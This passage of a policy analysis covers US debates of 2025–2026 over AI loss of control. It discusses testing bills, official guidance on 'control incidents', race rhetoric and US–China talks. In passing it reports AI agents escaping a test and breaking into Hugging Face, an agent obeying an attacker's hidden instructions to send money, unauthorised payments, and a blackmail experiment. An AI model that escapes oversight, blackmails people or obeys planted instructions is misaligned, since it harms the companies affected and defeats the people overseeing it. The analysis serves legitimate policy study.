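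Clark asked for the renamed federal institute to do more testing for both "national security risks" and "further afield ones, like the blackmail example". He placed the blackmail outside national security while asking a national security audience to pay for research on it. An official with a tight budget could accept this distinction and fund only the testing for national security risks.

Beall wanted federal guardrails that would replace state laws, and he wanted exported chips to be tracked. He argued that America could accept guardrails and keep its lead if it also slowed China down, because the two countries' relative speed mattered. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring tests of advanced models. The institute continued its evaluations, but the ones it published focused on Chinese models, which supports the objection that foreign models come first.

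The objection has limits, because an agency that deals with actual break-ins can't easily treat the problem as foreign. Under the June 2026 executive order on innovation and security, the government asks American developers for access to their models, and most of the best-known incidents since then have involved American companies.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would make testing compulsory. The Department of Energy, which is also responsible for America's nuclear weapons, would have to set up the testing programme within 90 days.

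The bill applies to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold Biden used for most models in 2023. They would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who refused, or who released a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill does not let the department stop a release because of bad test results. A developer that took part and supplied the information could release its model even if the tests showed that the model deceived its operators. Within 360 days, the department would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licensing. It would also have to propose ways to manage artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization".

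The senators used both the old vocabulary and the new. The bill's list of risks starts with national security but also includes civil liberties and jobs, and elsewhere the bill refers to "existential threats to humanity". Senator Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that the programme would track "AI safety concerns". FedScoop noted that the proposal came as Trump was moving away from his predecessor's safety-centred approach. Hawley therefore didn't need to avoid the word "safety" to sponsor a bill on loss of control, but the bill didn't pass.

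The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026, and no bill requiring such tests had become law by late November. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027.

The bill's main weakness as a way to study loss of control is secrecy. It offers "standardized and classified" testing, and any outside assessments would also be classified. Developers would receive a formal report on their own models and Congress would receive the department's plan, but the bill would not require the department to publish its results.

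Secrecy is harder to justify for a test of whether a model resists being shut down than for a test on pathogens. Other developers need to know how the tester provoked the behaviour so that they can look for it in their own models. Congress heard about the blackmail experiment because Anthropic chose to publish it. If the work had been classified, Clark might not have been able to describe it at a public hearing.

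Some details should stay secret, such as an unpatched software flaw that agents used to escape. Once the flaw is patched, there is much less reason to hide what happened. The bill could have required the department to publish results after a delay, or with the dangerous parts removed. That would have answered much of this objection without moving the tests to a civilian agency.

### The official definition of a control incident

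The idea that loss of control threatens national security appeared in official guidance on "control incidents" on 16 October 2026. In these incidents, AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to, and those actions compromise their operator's limits or oversight. The renamed US institute at NIST wrote the guidance with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the operator's limits can be explicit or implicit.

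The agencies contrasted this with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble. An event can be both. The one at Hugging Face was a control incident for OpenAI, because its agents left the test they were supposed to stay in, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments and the unauthorised operation of machinery, so a control incident need not involve hacking.

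The table compares the agencies' definition, which leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, with the two earlier ones.

| Case | RAND report | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | October 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 | No: nothing catastrophic could follow | Yes, read literally: it went against an instruction | No: the action is not significant |
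| Agents in a test break into Hugging Face | Arguable: oversight failed, but the harm was limited | Yes: they went beyond the intended scope | Yes |
| An agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions and sends him money | Only if the result could be catastrophic | Yes: it broke its operator's rules | No: an adversary instructed it |

The bill's definition is too broad to be useful on its own, because testers could find a "loss-of-control scenario" in almost any model within minutes. The agencies avoided this problem by adding the word "significant".

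The Mitiga executive objects to the exclusion of hijacked agents. He also complains that the guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents, although none of the victims on his list was doing either when an agent affected it. The second complaint is fair. The first is weaker, because existing cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks, and a developer needs different remedies for an agent that an outsider tricked than for one that went wrong on its own. But a victim may not be able to tell which happened until well into an investigation.

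The exclusion is the most important part of the definition for the national security argument, because the NSA and CISA chose not to list rogue agents as just another type of cyber attack.

The guidance is voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark, since a court or an insurer could use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Until then, companies can be slow to acknowledge breaches. TechRadar reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model.

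### Whether Hugging Face changed minds

Advocates had been calling loss of control a security matter for more than a year before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Clark and Beall testified in June 2025. The RAND report and the White House's AI Action Plan, which supported research on control, both came out that July, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill followed in September. By the summer of 2026, none of this had produced a federal requirement to test for loss of control, so the wording alone was probably not enough to persuade Congress or the White House.

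The wording did have some effect inside NIST. NIST's slides for its May 2026 workshop, held two months before the intrusion, described its proposed work on misuse and malfunction as concerning harm "particularly to national security and public safety". Officials were therefore already prepared to treat a malfunction as a national security threat.

The Hugging Face attack did not immediately change the administration's policy. The White House finished its framework for testing models in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, and left it voluntary and limited to hacking. The deadline was already close, so the news may have come too late for a rewrite.

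Some reactions that seem to show changed minds came from people who already held those views. Axios reported in September that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, but he had sponsored a bill on loss of control a year earlier. According to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, but it had already asked in June for mandatory testing of the most powerful models.

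The October guidance is better evidence. NIST's proposals in May did not include a separate document on agents that go astray during training and testing. The agencies published such a document less than three months after OpenAI's discovery, and its subject closely matches what went wrong at OpenAI. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST described it as progress on the Action Plan. But an agency has an obvious reason to credit the president's plan rather than an American company's embarrassing failure, so that description is weak evidence of what prompted the work. Other incidents had also come to light by October, and nobody outside the agencies can say how much each contributed.

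The government reacted fastest when it was itself affected. The Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents one day after Anthropic reported the visa applications. The applications had done almost no harm, whereas the attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. The force did not exist in July, which partly explains the slower response to that attack.

Real incidents seem to have influenced officials more than the security wording did, but so far officials have only moved from general plans to specific guidance and demands with no stated penalty. The wording may have affected who responded, since the NSA helped write the guidance. CISA would probably have taken part anyway, because companies had been hacked. A requirement to report control incidents would be much stronger evidence that officials had changed their minds, since the administration kept its testing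 framework voluntary even after the Hugging Face incident. Clayton's task force has until February 2027 to decide whether to recommend such a requirement.

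## American leadership as an argument for safety, and whether it feeds the race

Safety advocates have argued that precautions would help the United States lead in AI, to persuade politicians who care little about the technology's dangers but very much want to stay ahead of China. Critics think this approach backfires, because leaders who believe they are in a race become less willing to accept anything that might slow them down.

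### Four ways that safety might help America lead

The most commercial argument is that customers prefer products they can trust. Amodei made it in October 2025, after David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he replied that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months while it deployed AI "thoughtfully and responsibly". This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show that the care caused the growth, since customers may simply have liked what the models could do.

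Some also hope that other countries will adopt American standards, so that strict tests in the United States would protect people abroad too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in 2026, writing on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race narrative, quotes the post alongside conservative attacks on Bernie Sanders for discussing international cooperation with two Chinese scientists. Bessent did not say how strict the American standard should be. The administration's main test for frontier models is classified, so other countries could not copy it.

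Export controls on chips are supposed to put China further behind, so that American developers have time to slow down and test more. This was the "breathing room" that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023. By July 2025 Anthropic was presenting strict controls as a step towards "securing American AI leadership". In his October statement, Amodei still opposed selling advanced chips to China but no longer mentioned breathing room. He wrote that "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips" would help the Chinese Communist Party win the race. This would give an official who accepted it a reason to keep chips out of China, but not to use the resulting lead to slow down and test more.

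The last argument is that America would lose its lead after a serious accident, because frightened politicians would impose much harsher rules. Mark Beall came close to making this argument when he warned Congress of an overreaction like the one he blamed for the loss of nuclear energy. So far politicians have not overreacted to AI incidents, even after the attack on Hugging Face, though that attack did far less damage than a reactor accident could.

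Opponents of regulation invoke leadership too. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047 because it would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Amodei answered a similar charge against California's later law, SB 53, by noting that it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Republicans and Democrats both talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a hearing at which the Republican senator Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

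These politicians may not agree on what winning would mean. Biden's officials worried about the moment when one country builds AI that gives it a lasting advantage, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is near. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Export controls work against that goal because they lose America customers. An advocate who persuades an official to care about leadership may therefore strengthen the case for selling chips to China.

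### The charge against race rhetoric

The critics' argument has three steps:

1. Talk of a race convinces leaders that they are in one.
2. Leaders who believe this expect caution to cost them more.
3. Safety advocates who talk this way therefore make their own proposals harder to pass.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned that developers and governments might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. They considered the narrative separately because talk of a race can do harm before any race exists, for example by starting one.

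Transformer argues that Washington believes it is in a race to AGI that China has not entered. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The government has not centralised the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

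Companies that wanted contracts or lighter rules may have persuaded Washington that a race to AGI was on, even if Chinese policy did not. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

The rhetoric may also make it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. This is a single remark, but it describes the effect critics fear.

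The second step is less reliable. Biden's senior officials privately told Axios reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning the race. Yet Biden introduced the compulsory reporting duties of 2023. His officials were relying on chip controls to keep America ahead, so they may have thought they could be cautious at home without losing the lead. Belief in a race probably discourages caution most when leaders think they are only just ahead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order.

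### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for racing on its own terms. They accept its assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

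- A nuclear-armed rival that feared for its survival might attack the project before it succeeded.
- Losing control of a system that could defeat the world's strongest armies would be catastrophic, and progress fast enough to produce such a system would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could end democracy in the country that built it.

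Katzke and Futerman use an example to explain why a government might build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of it, which would be a disaster. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider just as bad. They will go ahead because holding back seems riskier. If they put the chance of China building it at only 5%, they would hold back. Speeches that raised their estimate from 5% to 20% could therefore change their decision even if China had done nothing new.

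The paper calls this a "trust dilemma". Each country likes mutual restraint best, but will race if it expects the other to. The table shows what one country gains from each outcome, using the paper's illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. It needs so little trust because mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a race. If restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so. If restraint were worth less than 2, the country would gain by racing whatever its rival did, and the situation would be the better-known prisoner's dilemma.

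The conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous a race would be. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, and someone who thought it would be easy to control could reasonably pick numbers that make racing the better option. The paper also distinguishes a race to superintelligence from a general technological lead over China, which the United States could pursue without such a race, so its argument does not apply to every call for American leadership.

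### A model of safety under competition

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can push a team into risks it would rather avoid. Each team has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

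Each team receives:

- 1 if it builds a successful AI
- 1 − *e* if another team builds a successful AI
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whichever team built it.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.8. The leader would like to choose a safety level of 0.5. But the other team could then win by choosing a level just below 0.3, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so it would race.

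To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety until the other team gains nothing by overtaking it. That happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, or 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The other team could then win only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, and it would do equally well by letting the leader win, since 0.25 × (1 − 0.8) is also 0.05. The leader therefore builds an AI with a 75% chance of causing a disaster. Both teams would have done better if the leader had been able to stay at 0.5.

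| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

This formula lends support both to supporters of export controls, who hope a bigger lead will make the leader safer, and to critics of race rhetoric, who fear more enmity will make it less safe. If a campaign for American leadership doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would stay at 50%.

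Some race rhetoric implies very high enmity. According to Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen argued against safety regulation by writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Taken literally, this means a Chinese victory would be at least as bad as an AI disaster, an enmity of 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues mention values above 1 but leave them out of their calculations.

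Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* set at 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to about 67% if every team knows everyone's, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks. Adding a third team raises that 67% to 75%. This matters if the main competitors are American. A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. If so, chip controls against China would not reduce that rivalry.

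The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. An agent that keeps deleting its customers' files would be hard to sell, so a company has a selfish reason to fix it. The leading team would then be safer than the formula predicts, but only against faults that appear before a disaster.

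The model also has only one round, whereas real governments can watch each other for years and respond to caution with caution. Because enmity is an input, the model can show what would happen if speeches increased it, but not whether they do.

### Three replies to the critics

Defenders of leadership arguments can answer that the competition came before the rhetoric. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing began with that plan, according to Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accept that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy".

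This reply is right about competition in general, but does not show that China is racing to build superintelligence. In the same speech, Xi combined ambition with caution, warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes such a race, concluded in 2025 that it had not yet begun, though some people seemed to believe it had. If so, American leaders could still turn ordinary competition into something more dangerous by insisting that the race is already under way.

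A second reply is that a country with a secure lead can use it to work on safety. The formula supports this, since a leader can choose complete safety if its lead is at least as large as enmity. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race to superintelligence would give anyone such a secure lead. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres. It would be less likely to attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no extra time for safety. Spies could also steal the leader's model weights, which would erase much of its advantage.

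Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so each country might misjudge who is ahead, and that the United States might not win. Even a leader that knew its lead was safe would still have to choose caution. In the model, it always chooses caution because it gains nothing by finishing early, but a real company might want the extra months of sales.

The most hopeful reply is that China and the United States share an interest in avoiding loss of control, because neither would benefit from winning the race if it could not control what it had built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, a politician could want America to lead and still accept a limit on both countries.

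Each side would still need to know that the other was keeping to the agreement, because a country that cannot tell whether its rival is cheating has a reason to race even if both leaders want to stop. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control badly suited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

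### The cancelled signing and Amodei's essay

Events since late 2025 give some evidence about these arguments, although nobody can know what leaders would have done without talk of a race. The clearest support for the critics came in May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of his order on testing because, by his own account, he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

He signed a version with a shorter review twelve days later, so the belief made caution harder without ruling it out. Safety advocates may have reinforced that belief, but they did not create it. Trump had made "global AI dominance" official policy in January 2025, before advocacy groups sent him their submissions praising American leadership.

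Amodei's language changed during this period. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that Amodei met administration officials in December 2025 and that Anthropic agreed with Trump on "the importance of America and its democratic allies winning the AI race". On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation.

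The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Two of the main competitors had therefore supported moving more carefully after years of talking about a race with China, which suggests that such talk does not prevent the people who use it from later supporting caution. But outside evaluators alone do not slow a company down. Coordinating the pace of progress would be a greater sacrifice for the companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators.

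Trump had rejected the idea of new guardrails by 14 September. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report from that day in which he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America would keep its lead over China. Amodei had said much the same about winning nine months earlier, which made it harder for him to object to the premise. He could only argue that America was more likely to win if it was careful. Trump's reply fits the critics' account, but it is weak evidence that Amodei's earlier language did any damage, because Trump had opposed guardrails long before the essay.

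### Chip sales to China

The dispute over chips tests whether appeals to leadership can protect a policy that safety advocates want. Washington began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. In December 2025, less than two months after Amodei's statement, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Companies could ship at most half as many chips to China as to American customers, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

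Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said selling the chips would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Amodei had opposed such sales in the name of American leadership, and Kessler defended them on similar grounds. Three unnamed people say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, although the records list them as not yet shipped (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

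China's government then limited the imports because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that the government had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. About 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, and then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

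The day before, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules again, moving to limit sales to data centres abroad that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The limits came during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia, which Beijing called a smear, so the scandal may have prompted them more than any argument about leadership did.

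The chip sales weaken the argument that export controls buy time for caution, because American officials gave up part of the country's advantage to make them when they could have used it for more testing. But the sales also weaken the first step of the critics' argument. A government convinced that it was in a desperate race to superintelligence would hardly have sold its rival hundreds of thousands of the chips needed to compete. Trump's officials apparently meant a race for market share.

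Nobody can say how much time the controls have gained. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Yet the best Chinese models trailed by only months in the British institute's hacking tests. If both estimates are right, a lead of years in chips may produce a lead of only months in models, and developers would have little time to be careful.

### The US–China dialogue

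In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin regular talks on AI, which the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The talks would cover risks and benefits. The two governments would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

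Bessent had earlier warned against letting any other nation set the standard. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to agree to new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

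Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals who know each other's capabilities can be more dangerous, but this is not a strong objection to the exchange, because a government can explain how it tests AI models for dangerous abilities without revealing how far ahead its companies are. In their model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, so anything that builds trust also helps.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent considered this one of the trip's main achievements. According to China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's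 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance is a weak source for such an important claim, and Bessent's account includes nothing so general.

The talks support the view that both countries want to avoid losing control of AI. They also show that two years of race rhetoric did not make cooperation impossible, so the strongest version of the critics' charge is wrong. A weaker version still stands, because neither government has yet agreed to anything that would slow its companies down. Keeping people in charge of launching attacks does not stop AI developers from building more powerful models as fast as they like. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese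 models.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said more bluntly that AI had some bad elements and needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow any global regulation that might restrain it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

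## How Republicans responded

Republicans disagreed about AI, so a phrase that won over one group could put off another. Woolf describes a split in Trump's coalition between technology-minded libertarians, such as Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen, and nationalist populists, such as Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Many religious conservatives share the populists' distrust of AI companies. Other conservatives care mainly about China.

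| Group | Prominent members | What appealed to them | What made them suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-friendly officials and donors | David Sacks, Ted Cruz, Marc Andreessen | Innovation, dominance, a single national standard | "Safety", warnings of doom, state regulation |
| National security conservatives | John Moolenaar, Brian Mast | Keeping chips and secrets from China | Limits that might let China catch up |
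| Populists and religious conservatives | Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer, Marsha Blackburn | Children, states' rights, human dignity | Technology companies, and federal laws that would shield them |

The groups overlap. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, sponsored a bill on loss of control that cites national security, and Politico described his AI campaign as a "populist push", according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026).

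### Technology-friendly officials and donors

Security arguments appealed to these Republicans mainly when security meant beating a rival. On 10 September 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he shared the fears of AI researchers, one of whom had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. He replied, "No, I don't have any" (Gil, 2026, *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction*). He was concerned instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI".

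Conservative supporters of the White House treated caution about AI as the threat to American leadership. Independent Women (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that a "fear-based approach" could undermine American AI dominance, and that without one national standard the country risked losing its lead to China. Advocates who told these readers that safety would help America lead were therefore competing with a simpler argument, also based on American leadership, that caution would hold the country back.

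Donors also favoured the language of innovation. In March 2026 Sacks endorsed the Innovation Council, a group that said it would spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer reported in *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* that it could find no record of election spending by the group, and that the group's promotional video had 15 views.

### National security conservatives

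Security arguments worked best on Republicans when the target was China. In November 2026 Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the chip sales that Trump's Commerce Department had approved. According to Lau and colleagues, the approvals covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Speaker Mike Johnson then supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Safety advocates were not solely responsible, because the spying scandal at Nvidia had added to the pressure.

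Republicans were more hesitant about rules for American companies. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's stronger version, which would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, despite years of language presenting AI safety as security.

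The word "safety" regained some respectability. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became a co-chair of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

### Populists and religious conservatives

Bannon mostly warned about jobs. Amy Kremer, a veteran Tea Party activist who organised the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, said she became involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. She complained that a ham sandwich faces more regulation than AI, according to NDTV's *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion*. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin proposed a liability bill that would classify AI systems as products.

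Religious conservatives had a different objection. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the central issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos", since people who believe God made humans in his image do not want a machine to supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" possible. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 took a milder position. They wanted to see AI "accelerating responsibly" and did not want to slow it down.

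Allen also described loss of control in populist terms. At a debate in Dallas in September 2026, he called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" who had "already broken out and invaded other companies" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). He was probably referring to the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, which a security official would recognise but would be unlikely to describe in terms of immigration.

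### The ban on state AI laws

Populists showed their strength in the summer of 2025, before most of them had taken a position on testing frontier models. The House had passed Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", with a provision that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she hadn't known about the provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

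Supporters said differing state laws would hold back American companies competing with China. Ted Cruz, who led the push for the provision in the Senate, had help from Altman, who told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. To win over doubters, senators cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding, according to The Markup (2025).

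Republican opponents talked most about children. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who had just helped pass a law on AI and child protection, said "it's really important that we don't beta-test on our kids". Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told colleagues that while Congress had failed to act, the states were "protecting children in the virtual space" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

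Sarah Huckabee Sanders, governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors (2025) also defended the states' right to make their own laws, asking Congress to let the states remain "laboratories of democracy". They endorsed "American AI dominance" and called AI the next front in industrial competition with China, but wrote that America should not sacrifice people's "health, safety, and prosperity" to win. They also wanted rules "ensuring safety and fairness", two words that NIST had told its partner scientists in March to drop.

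The governors' examples of good state laws covered copyright, sexual images, the use of people's likenesses and telling customers when they are dealing with AI. Their letter does not mention weapons or loss of control over AI. These Republicans used "safety" in its ordinary sense of protecting the public.

Distrust of technology companies persisted throughout the campaign. Blackburn warned that the ban could let them "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk. Some Republicans also objected because they feared for their states' internet grants, Axios (2025) reported.

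Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on a compromise that would have exempted laws on child safety and on copying musicians' voices. It still threatened any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and she withdrew from the deal. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

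Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost, and the head of a children's advocacy group said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. The opposition that mattered came from a smaller group. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had all opposed the ban, which could not pass without enough Republican votes.

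Cruz blamed outsiders, including China and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI". Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the many Republican governors, legislators and attorneys general who had opposed him. The conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

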